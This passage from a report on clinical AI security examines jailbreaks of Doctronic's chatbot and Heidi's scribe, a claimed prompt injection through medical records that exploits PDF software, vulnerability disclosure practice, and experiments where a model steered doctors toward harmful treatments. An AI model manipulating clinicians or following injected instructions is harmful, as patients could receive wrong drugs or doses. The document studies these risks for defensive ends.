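Much of the public argument was about the system in Doctronic's Utah renewal pilot rather than the one researchers tested. Axios opened its report by saying researchers had tricked the system behind that pilot, though it added that they had tested the company's public chatbot. Doctronic and Utah's AI office both say the results don't apply to the pilot.

| | Public chatbot | Utah renewal pilot |
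|---|---|---|
| Task | Discusses a health problem and writes a note for a doctor | Renews a prescription that a licensed provider has already written |
| Source of the drug and dose | The conversation and any saved note | The record of earlier prescriptions |
| Drugs | The note can name any drug, but the company says it never prescribes controlled ones | About 190, none of them controlled |
| Doctor's role | Decides whether to prescribe | Approves every renewal in the first phase |
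| Did Mindgard test it? | Yes | No |

The list of 190 drugs also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days. Pavelle told MedCity News that the system checks doses and drug interactions against outside databases and passes anything unusual to a doctor.

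These limits would protect against the opioid attack because ordinary software enforces them. If the program takes the drug and dose from a prescription record, nothing the patient types can turn 10 mg into 30 mg, even if the chatbot's reply accepts the change. Pavelle compared the attack to convincing a chatbot that red is green. He is right about how such a design should work, but outsiders have only the company's and the state's word that the product works this way. Peter Garraghan, who founded the testing company, replied that his team could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed.

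The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". This leaves the same gap, because someone trying to trick the system isn't a typical user. The office added that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation, and those should work against anyone.

A prescription record also can't show whether a drug still suits the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy warns that a prescription can stay active in dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug. Suppose Mrs Calder has a stomach bleed and her doctor stops the apixaban. If she, or a relative who handles her medicines, tells the renewal system that nothing has changed, the drug and dose will match the record. A lie or a misunderstanding is enough to cause this, without any prompt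 injection.

Pavelle pointed out to MedCity News that there probably isn't a large black market for statins. That's a fair answer to the worry that people will trick the system to get drugs they can sell, but it doesn't address the risk that a blood thinner has become dangerous for the person taking it. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. The extra conditions Utah proposed for apixaban, a blood thinner, would help because a current laboratory result is harder to fake than an answer to a screening question about bleeding.

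The pilot originally called for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI handled that class alone, Becker's Hospital Review reported in January. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described a doctor's approval as required.

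Results from the first five months give some idea of what the reviewing doctors add. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. That comes to

$$0.72 \times 0.09 \approx 6.5\%$$

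of all requests. Without the review, those patients would have received a renewal that a doctor wanted to look into first. Many of the renewals may have been safe anyway. The AI also erred in the cautious direction, since the doctors thought that 31% of the cases it passed to them did not need their attention.

The doctors who made these judgements work for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small. The state has begun an independent review. Even a perfect result on 250 renewals would leave much doubt about rare errors. If the true rate of dangerous errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is $(1-p)^{250}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1.2%. If none of those 250 patients tried to manipulate the system, the result would provide almost no evidence about how it responds to manipulation.

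Another Utah pilot does not require an earlier prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that chooses a first acne treatment from photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. A doctor approves prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. The next 400 get theirs directly from the app, and a doctor reviews them afterwards each week. Later, a doctor reviews a sample of at least 10% each month. The app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, so a manipulated answer could do little harm. But if a company used the same approach for stronger drugs, the software would have no earlier prescription to check the model's choice against.

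### A scribe that gave a forbidden diagnosis

Heidi, the scribe from Melbourne, is available in every emergency department in New Zealand. It drafts notes, referral letters and follow-up summaries, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'Faster and more efficient'*. The doctor is supposed to review and confirm each draft, as Geekzone's *Heidi AI Scribe to Be Rolled Out Across New Zealand's Emergency Departments* explains. In a trial at one hospital, the scribe cut average paperwork time from about 17 minutes per patient to just over four.

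The scribe's system prompt forbids it to suggest its own diagnoses, tests or treatments. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* describes a February 2026 test of that rule. The testers wrote a fictional case about a 58-year-old woman with two days of tiredness, nausea and what she called indigestion. She also had diabetes and high blood pressure, she got breathless on stairs, and her father had died of a heart attack. She thought she might have a stomach bug, but a doctor would want to rule out a heart problem.

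The scribe refused when the testers asked it for a diagnosis. They then used typed prompts to get the model to replace its rules with permissive ones, and it gave a diagnosis. It also gave advice on poisoning people and making bombs.

Mindgard treats the diagnosis as a failure whether or not it was correct, but the difference matters to the patient. A scribe could help her by drawing a tired doctor's attention to her heart, or delay her treatment by agreeing that she has a stomach bug. The invented case shows that the model was able to diagnose and that an instruction in the prompt was not enough to stop it, but a single case can't show how often the model would be right.

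Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, told Radio New Zealand that a clinician could harm a patient this way only by manipulating the scribe on purpose and then acting on its answer (Green, *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*). He said that "nothing" could actually happen to users. He denied that the result was a vulnerability in the product and said it was equivalent to getting forbidden content out of any general-purpose AI.

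Mindgard argues that a scribe is riskier than a general chatbot because the hospital has approved it and it already has the patient's details. A busy doctor might trust its diagnosis more, and wouldn't have to open another program to get one. This is plausible, but the testers offer no evidence that clinicians use scribes for diagnosis. Doctors who want an AI's opinion can also use tools designed to give one, which are probably a better choice than a manipulated scribe.

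Heidi and Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public hospitals, both said the test had exposed no patient data. Sonny Taite, Health New Zealand's director of digital innovation and AI, called the problem a "minor issue" that stayed within an isolated test session. He said it had affected no users and had not connected to the health service's systems. Mindgard says it used no real patient records, and it confirmed in a later test that Heidi had fixed the reported problems.

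So there is no real dispute about privacy. The replies contain less about the advice itself, which was the more important finding for patients. Green adds some confusion by writing that the scribe "rewrote its own code". The model wrote new instructions within a conversation, but the product's code stayed the same, so the effect did not spread to other users.

The testers typed their prompts as a user of the product, so the test also doesn't show whether someone other than the clinician could produce the same effect. The parts of the system prompt that Mindgard published show that the consultation transcript and the clinician's notes go into the same input as the rules, so in principle a patient could say something during the visit that the model treats as an instruction. The testers don't report trying this.

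### A record that could steer an unnamed scribe

An attack through a record would be more serious, because the clinician would not know about it. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes one against an unnamed AI scribe, which wrote up consultations in several countries and many specialties, from dentistry to emergency care. A HiddenLayer researcher noticed a doctor using the scribe during an appointment in autumn 2025, and the team says it found the attack within two hours.

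According to this account, hidden instructions in an imported medical record could make the model write text that exploited the software that creates PDFs. Such software often accepts formatting commands along with the words to print, for example a command to insert a logo from a file. If the software doesn't check the model's output, anyone who controls that output can also give the software commands. HiddenLayer says this software could read internal files and passwords.

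The claimed access includes the scribe company's cloud accounts, its connections to hospitals' record systems and the transcripts of all consultations from the previous two weeks. An attacker could take the stolen data out inside ordinary-looking PDFs.

The chain depends on two separate weaknesses. The model follows instructions in a patient's record, and the PDF software processes whatever the model writes without checking it. Engineers know how to deal with the second. HiddenLayer recommends checking the model's output before using it and running the PDF software where it has no access to passwords. These measures would prevent the theft, but the hidden instructions could still affect the clinical note.

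For example, if Mrs Calder's doctor imported the referral letter into a scribe with this weakness, hidden text in the letter could instruct the model to leave her kidney result out of the draft. The doctor would probably check the draft against her memory of the conversation, so she might never notice that a number from the letter was missing. The account focuses on stolen data and doesn't describe a test of this kind, so it provides only indirect evidence that an attacker could make the scribe give harmful advice.

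There are good reasons to be cautious about the whole account. HiddenLayer sells security products and ends the account with an invitation to book a demonstration. It doesn't name the vendor, so hospitals can't find out whether they use the product, and nobody else can easily check the claims. It also doesn't include a reply from the vendor or say whether the vendor fixed the problem. There is no known independent confirmation.

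The title also calls the case a breach, although the text doesn't identify any attacker or victim. The text mixes what the researchers found with what an attacker could do, so it is hard to tell how much of the access they demonstrated. Each step is technically plausible, and the first resembles the attacks on agents in the DTap tests, but that doesn't confirm the account. This case deserves much less weight than the other two, for which there are named products and replies from the companies.

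### Has an attack harmed a patient?

None of the testers, companies or public bodies quoted in these accounts reports a confirmed attack that harmed a patient. About three months into the Utah pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the reviewing doctors as posing no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk.

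Mindgard mentions a teenager in California who died after asking ChatGPT how to combine drugs. He was using a general chatbot for himself, not attacking a clinical tool. The case is evidence that people may act on dangerous advice from a chatbot, but it doesn't show that anyone has used a clinical adviser to harm someone else.

The lack of reported cases is only partly reassuring. If a doctor followed a manipulated note and the patient took too much of a drug, it would look like an ordinary prescribing error. Someone would have to notice the harm, trace it to the note, and discover that tampering had caused the mistake. A patient who tricked the system to get a drug would have no reason to report it, and a patient tricked by a relative might never find out.

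Such attacks may also be very rare. The people with the best access often have simpler ways to cause harm, such as forging a laboratory report, and many products have only recently come into use. To tell a tampered answer from an ordinary mistake, an investigator would need the full input the model received, including any hidden text in the letter, and not just the finished note.

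## How are flaws reported, fixed and made public?

The usual way to report a flaw that makes a clinical AI tool give dangerous advice is coordinated disclosure. The tester tells the vendor privately and publishes the flaw after a fix or an agreed period, which gives the vendor time to fix it before others learn the attack. Researchers and software companies developed this practice for ordinary programs, and it suits AI products less well.

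### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a referral letter can make a hospital's AI tool recommend too much apixaban. She and the vendor would normally go through five steps:

1. Report. She writes privately to the vendor, naming the product, the steps that trigger the fault and the harm she thinks it could cause.
2. Triage. The vendor's security staff repeat her steps, judge how serious the result is and decide how quickly to act.
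3. Fix. Engineers change the product, perhaps by stripping hidden text from letters before the model receives them. Until that is ready, the vendor might tell hospitals to turn off letter imports.
4. Retest. She tries the attack again on the changed product.
5. Publication. She and the vendor describe the flaw publicly, often with a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list so that hospitals can look it up.

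If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the person who found it can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also coordinates reports, including those about medical devices. CERT/CC tries to verify each report before contacting the vendor, but it may turn down a valid one because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

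A coordinator also sets a deadline for publication. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing something many products share, such as a technical standard. If a vendor disagrees with the assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows publication after 45 days if a vendor is unresponsive or won't agree to a reasonable timetable. CISA asks the researcher to check the fix where possible. Under Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a testing laboratory can check the fix if the researcher or vendor won't cooperate.

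### Two reports by the same testers

Mindgard's attacks on Doctronic's chatbot and Heidi's scribe led to very different exchanges with the two companies. All the dates below are from 2026 and come from Mindgard's accounts.

| Step | Doctronic | Heidi |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find the flaw | 9 January | 3 February |
| First contact | 23 January | 19 February |
| Testers send the details | 23 January | 23 February |
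| Company's response | An employee passes the report to an internal team; automatic messages close the support ticket on 25 and 29 January | The company first declines unsolicited reports, then its security team asks for the details the same day |
| Retest confirms a fix | None recorded | 1 March |
| Testers publish | 3 March | 18 March |
| Time from details to publication | 39 days | 23 days |

Mindgard used Doctronic's customer support form to ask how to report a flaw, and the support system handled the report like any other customer query. On 27 January Mindgard wrote that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. The only later reply it lists is the second automatic closure of its query. The timeline includes no contact with CERT/CC or CISA, the obvious next step. Under CERT/CC's standard deadline, the flaw would have been made public on 9 March, six days after Mindgard published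 it.

Mindgard was also slow. It waited 14 days to contact Doctronic and 16 days to contact Heidi, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger to patients.

Heidi's first reply was the worse of the two, since the company refused to discuss the flaw at all. In its disclosure guide, CERT/CC advises vendors to assume that anyone who bothers to report a problem probably wants to reduce harm. Heidi changed its position only after Mindgard said it would publish, so the threat seems to have worked. Heidi then gave the testers access to a test version of the product, and they confirmed the fix within a week.

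Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, told the Otago Daily Times that the company had identified the problem and its fixes before Mindgard got in touch. That could be true, since Heidi may have made the change between 3 February, when the attack worked, and 23 February, when it told the testers that its new guardrails blocked the attack. The retest doesn't show who found the problem first.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The sample came from lists of general AI products, so the figures for clinical software could differ.

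### Heidi's rules for testers

Heidi has since published rules that should prevent another refusal like that. Heidi Health's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), first issued in March, gives an address for reports, which the company aims to confirm and triage within five business days. The company then agrees with the tester on a date for the fix, no later than 90 days after confirming receipt unless both want longer. If the company doesn't respond within those five days, the tester may publish after giving another five business days' written notice.

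The policy also includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith. Testers must take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, avoid disrupting the service and give Heidi time to fix the flaw before publishing. This protection matters because trying to get harmful output from an AI product usually breaks its terms of use.

Heidi's scope for security testing includes prompt injection and tampering with stored information that makes the model repeat an error. The latter closely resembles the saved-note problem that Mindgard reported at Doctronic. In testing guidelines added in June, Heidi asks testers to explain the harm in clinical terms, for example how made-up output could mislead a prescriber.

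The rules conflict on when testers need permission. The policy excludes tests on the live product without written permission, while the guidelines allow manual tests on a tester's own account without asking. The safe harbour depends on following the policy, so a careful tester would get permission anyway. The guidelines also forbid high-volume prompting to map the system's behaviour, which protects the service but makes it hard to measure how often an attack works.

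Heidi says it considers clinical impact when rating a flaw's severity, but all its examples are problems such as stolen records, hijacked accounts and faulty web code. They don't show how serious Heidi would consider a flaw that let a tester make the scribe leave out a patient's allergy. By late July, Heidi Health's *Security Researcher Acknowledgments* (2026) listed eleven people who had made valid reports, but not what they had found.

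### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Welsh called the jailbreak of Heidi's scribe "a known property of large language models, not a vulnerability" in the product. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, also used the phrase "known property" when speaking to MedCity News about the attack on his company's chatbot.

Many vendors also exclude jailbreaks from the flaws they accept. Piao and colleagues found 11 references to jailbreaks in vendors' lists of accepted and excluded flaws, and only three of these listed jailbreaks as accepted, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely.

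A weakness still matters when it is well known. Everyone knows that people can forge paper prescriptions, but a pharmacy that never checked them would still have a security problem. If anything, a well-known weakness is more dangerous because more people know how to exploit it.

The companies have a better argument about who gets hurt, which is that a doctor who manipulates her own AI scribe knows what she has done. This is a fairly good defence of Heidi, at least for the attack that Mindgard tested. It doesn't work for Doctronic's public chatbot, where the patient does the manipulating and a doctor reads the result.

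Welsh's position also conflicts with his company's later guidelines. In them, Heidi calls AI vulnerabilities "first-class security issues" and invites reports of jailbreaks that could produce forbidden output in a clinical context. If Heidi's new guardrails blocked the attack, the weakness was partly in the product, regardless of the underlying model.

CERT/CC has handled jailbreaks as vulnerabilities at least once. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that got past safeguards using almost the same wording on each chatbot. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other on seven of those eight. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the shared weakness made an attack more likely.

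CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published its note on 25 April. Only DeepSeek had a statement in the note, arguing that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and that the "system prompt" its model had revealed was a hallucination. The note is inconsistent about DeepSeek, which it names among the services affected by the first jailbreak but later marks as unaffected. It also mentions statements from "various affected vendors", although its entries for all the other companies record that CERT/CC had received none.

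The note is good evidence that the ordinary disclosure process can accept a report of a jailbreak, but not that every jailbreak is serious. It concerns general chatbots and instructions for things like weapons and malware, not medical advice.

For a clinical product, the best way to tell misuse from a vulnerability is to look at where the manipulated output can go. If only the person who manipulated the model sees it, the problem is mostly misuse. If it can enter a chart, reach another clinician or trigger an order, the product has a vulnerability, even if nobody can fully fix the model. The vendor can still change the software around the model, for example by checking every dose before a note leaves the system. The label also affects the tester, because a vendor that excludes jailbreaks may not answer their report or protect them.

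### Why AI flaws are hard to fix and check

An LLM's output can vary between runs, so an attack that worked for the tester may fail when the vendor tries it. An attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about 51% of the time. The vendor might then reject a genuine report or believe that it has fixed a flaw when it hasn't. If each independent attempt works with probability $p$, a vendor that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs

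$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts, which is 14 for an attack that works 20% of the time and 149 for one that works 2% of the time. Piao and colleagues found that some vendors, including Meta, exclude AI problems that testers can't reproduce consistently. That makes triage easier, but a rare failure can still hurt someone if thousands of clinicians use the tool. Mindgard doesn't say how many times it repeated its attack on Heidi before it confirmed the fix.

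A fix may also block only the wording in the report. If a vendor filtered out the name of the fake regulator that Mindgard invented, an attacker could choose another. Engineers can often trace a flaw in ordinary software to a faulty piece of code and correct it, but an LLM's behaviour comes from billions of weights. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more hopeful than Google and argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. But they also report combining simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests in two of four leading models. A useful retest should therefore include new wordings as well as the original one. Mindgard confirmed only that Heidi had fixed the originally reported problems.

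A scribe, a triage chatbot and a guideline assistant might all run on the same company's LLM, each with its own system prompt and filters, so an attack on one may or may not work on the others. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, says that people who report a flaw in one system don't usually check whether other vendors share it (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). Outsiders often can't check, because the vendor doesn't tell them which model a product uses. Confidentiality agreements can make the problem worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for dangerous jailbreaks leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company about the same flaw.

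Hospitals may not know which version of a hosted AI tool they are using, because the vendor can replace the model or edit the system prompt without changing the product's name. With software installed on its own computers, a hospital can compare the version number with the list in a security notice. CERT/CC observes that operators often fix flaws in hosted services directly and are less likely to disclose them publicly. A hospital might therefore never learn that its tool had been vulnerable.

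Fixing a flaw doesn't correct notes that the tool has already written. If a manipulated summary put the wrong apixaban dose in a patient's chart in January, the error would still be there after the vendor improved its filter in March. Staff would need to know which product was affected and on what dates to find it.

### When does early publication help patients?

CERT/CC gives reasons both for waiting to publish a flaw and for publishing it. Vendors need time to fix it, and even 45 days can be difficult for a large organisation. But other people may already have found the flaw, and researchers who feel ignored often publish the details themselves to force a fix.

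The balance depends on two quantities. Suppose that publishing before a fix multiplies the number of attempted attacks by $k$, and that warned clinicians or hospitals stop a fraction $g$ of them. Assuming that unwarned users would have stopped almost none, publication reduces the number of successful attacks if

$$k(1 - g) < 1.$$

If publishing a flaw triples the number of attempts to exploit it, the warning has to stop more than two thirds of them for publication to reduce harm. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, but the content of the announcement affects both. A tester can help users stop more attempts by telling them what to check, and can limit the number of new attempts by leaving out the method.

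Doctors who receive Doctronic's notes could have protected patients if they had been warned to check every recommended dose against the drug's label, and they didn't need the text of the attack to do so. Yet Mindgard printed its fake announcements in full in its account of Doctronic, for which it had recorded no fix. In its account of Heidi, published after a confirmed fix, it blacked out most of the replacement instructions. It would have been safer to publish less about Doctronic, which might still be vulnerable.

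CSET's *Securing AI*, an older report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends more working demonstrations of flaws because users of machine-learning systems can't easily tell whether a flaw affects them without one. It also argues that disclosures should do more to inform users rather than concentrate on vendors. A working demonstration of a prompt attack, though, may be a paragraph that anyone can copy. Testers can send it privately to vendors and hospitals and publish only a description.

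Publishing a flaw early makes the most sense when attackers are already using it, or when the vendor won't act and clinicians can protect themselves. It is riskiest when the attack is easy to copy and the people at risk can't turn off the tool or check its answers, as with a patient who talks to a renewal system at home.

Money affects how flaws are reported and made public. Two of the four main findings Mindgard listed about Doctronic were about methamphetamine, perhaps because a drug-making recipe gets more attention than a wrong dose. Welsh warned that overstated findings make companies less willing to work with researchers. His concern is reasonable, but Heidi turned Mindgard away before Mindgard had published anything about Heidi's scribe.

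Vendors have reasons to play down a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that AI developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and may fear that a written record of a risk will help someone sue them. Both test AI systems for flaws and propose that developers fund rewards for this work, so they aren't neutral either. A retest by someone whom neither the vendor nor the tester pays would be more convincing, and a coordinator could arrange it.

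### Shared reporting and incident databases

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the user accessed it. Developers need those details because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.

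One alternative is a free online form with six required fields that produces a report in a standard format. The reporter can send the report to several developers, databases and coordinators at once, including CERT/CC, which can issue CVE numbers and contact other affected vendors. The form doesn't store reports by default, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

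This could help with flaws in shared base models, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The organisations listed for the 49 experts they consulted include AI companies, universities and security bodies, but no hospital or maker of clinical software. A report could reach the model's developer without reaching the hospitals that use the model.

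Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and publish statistics on how long fixes take. They are mainly concerned with weapons and cyberattacks. On a severity scale designed for those dangers, advice that triples one patient's opioid dose might rank near the bottom. A clinical scale would have to be based on how badly the advice could hurt a patient, how many patients it could reach and how likely a clinician is to notice the error.

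Incident databases record events after they happen. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as conditions that could lead to an incident. The databases don't always distinguish between the two.

The AI Incident Database is public and accepts submissions from anyone. It includes a news article about Lee and colleagues' laboratory tests, which involved no real patients. The article, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), repeats the paper's apparently swapped figure for the most dangerous scenarios. It also says that the unsafe advice persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models, which is wrong for Claude 3 Haiku.

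The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories. Its entry *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* labels Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot an incident and lists physical injury as the type of harm. The explanation cites doctors' concerns about side effects and drug interactions but doesn't identify an injured patient, so "hazard" would be the right label. The OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views, but anyone who used them to estimate how often clinical AI injures people would count this one as an injury.

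## Do clinicians notice when the advice has been manipulated?

Doctronic responded to the test of its chatbot partly by pointing out that a licensed physician reviews every prescription, and Heidi's scribe relies on the doctor to confirm each draft. Regulation often depends on clinicians' review too. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes clinicians as the last line of defence against a model's mistakes, whether a national regulator or a hospital oversees the tool. Hospitals without the staff to test AI systems rely even more on clinicians.

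Clinician review protects the patient only if the clinician rejects bad advice. In the most direct test so far, specialists working in their own field made the harmful choice about half the time when a model steered them towards it, and hardly any suspected manipulation.

### A model told to mislead specialists

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) released the test in October as a preprint, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for severe brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. The physicians worked through anonymised cases and made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions with help from a conversational model. At certain decision points, the model was meant to steer them towards either a correct option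 or a harmful one. Experts had agreed which options were correct and which were harmful.

Each physician used the same model under both sets of instructions, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups of doctors being equally skilled. The results cover 2,485 targeted decision points. Each figure in the "neither" row is 100 minus the other two percentages.

| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
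|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 51.

The physicians did not know that the instructions differed. If the researchers had warned them that one version would mislead them, they would probably have checked every sentence, and the experiment would have measured how well doctors resist advice they already distrust. Without that warning, they trusted the model as much as they normally trust such a tool. They still knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual, or less careful because no patient was at risk.

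Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about the model. The other 49 reported something unusual, but they may have become suspicious only after making a harmful decision. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

That last number matters less for the patient in the case than it seems to, because a doctor who rejects a bad recommendation protects the patient just as well if she thinks it is an ordinary mistake. Language models make many such mistakes, so she will usually be right. But she then has no reason to report an attack, and the same tampering can go on to affect other doctors' patients.

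The physicians seem to have differed in how well they resisted. If the decision points were split about evenly between the two conditions, each physician faced about 5.5 of them with the adversarial model. If each had an independent 49% chance of going wrong, the share of physicians with no harmful decisions would be

$$(1 - 0.49)^{5.5} \approx 2.5\%,$$

or about six people. In fact, 35 avoided every harmful option. The same calculation works well for the helpful model, predicting that 24 physicians would make at least one harmful decision, when 21 did. So some physicians were probably better at resisting the adversarial model, or had cases in which the harmful option was easier to reject. Experience doesn't clearly explain it, since Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection from it. It would be useful to know what those 35 did differently.

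### How far the result carries

The experiment had no group of physicians working without AI, so the 47-point difference combines the harm from the adversarial model with the benefit from the helpful one. For example, if physicians working alone would have chosen the harmful option 12% of the time, the adversarial model added 37 points and the helpful model removed 10. The helpful model was also better than an ordinary one, because its instructions steered it towards answers that experts had already agreed on. Still, if the adversarial model did no harm, specialists working alone would choose the harmful option nearly half the time, which is hard to believe.

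The attacker in this experiment also had a lot of control. The model pursued a harmful goal over a series of decisions because its instructions told it to. To achieve this in a real product, an attacker would need access to the system prompt or an injection strong enough to override it. A false kidney result in Mrs Calder's referral letter could make the tool recommend the wrong dose, but the tool would not be trying to talk the doctor out of any doubts.

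Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the cases were written ones. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient and ask a colleague, and a pharmacist may query the order. But the doctor also gets interrupted and has other patients waiting, so it isn't obvious whether the harmful-decision rate would be higher or lower there. A wrong apixaban dose may be easier to catch than a poor choice in neurocritical care, because the doctor can check a dose against the drug's label. The preprint has also not been peer reviewed, so the analysis may change.

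Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a peer-reviewed experiment on everyday decisions, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 and described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). They asked 233 people to rate four options, such as weight-loss medications or ways to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One of the three advisers was neutral. The other two had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one of these also used established influence tactics.

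After talking to a misaligned adviser, people had about five to eight times the odds of preferring an inferior option. Their preferences moved by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful, not far below the ratings for the neutral adviser. A hospital that judged its AI tool by doctors' satisfaction would therefore learn little about whether someone had tampered with it.

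### Wrong advice without a persuader

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. Studies of it help to separate the harm caused by persuasion in Barrit and colleagues' experiment from the harm caused by the advice being wrong. In these studies, researchers plant errors in the advice, but the software doesn't argue for them or adapt to the doctor's objections.

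The closest comparison is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

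Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The share of cases in which their first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice, also after adjustment.

Radiologists have done badly with much simpler advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating for each, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The rating was only a category on a standard scale, with no conversation. The table compares the share of correct answers in the three experiments.

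| Physicians | Bad advice | Correct with good advice | Correct with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurocritical care (Barrit and colleagues) | A conversation steering towards harm | 83% | 25% |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | Written recommendations, half of them wrong | 90.5% | 76.1% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | A wrong rating beside the image | 79.7% | 19.8% |
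| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | A wrong rating beside the image | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Pakistani result looks mild, but it averages over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only the flawed cases, and only the physicians who consulted the model, the loss per flawed case for those physicians was roughly

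$$\frac{18.3}{0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 52 \text{ percentage points}.$$

That is close to the 58 points that Barrit and colleagues' physicians lost. The estimate is rough, because the trial was small and diagnosing a case is a different task from choosing a treatment. But together with the mammogram results, it suggests that wrong advice can cause most of this damage without any persuasion. So in Mrs Calder's case, an attacker may not need to take over the conversation. Showing her doctor one plausible but wrong recommendation could be nearly as effective.

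Bad advice may mislead clinicians whether or not it comes from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians significantly less accurate regardless of its label. So a hospital can't solve the problem just by telling doctors to trust software less than they trust colleagues.

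### Why the review fails

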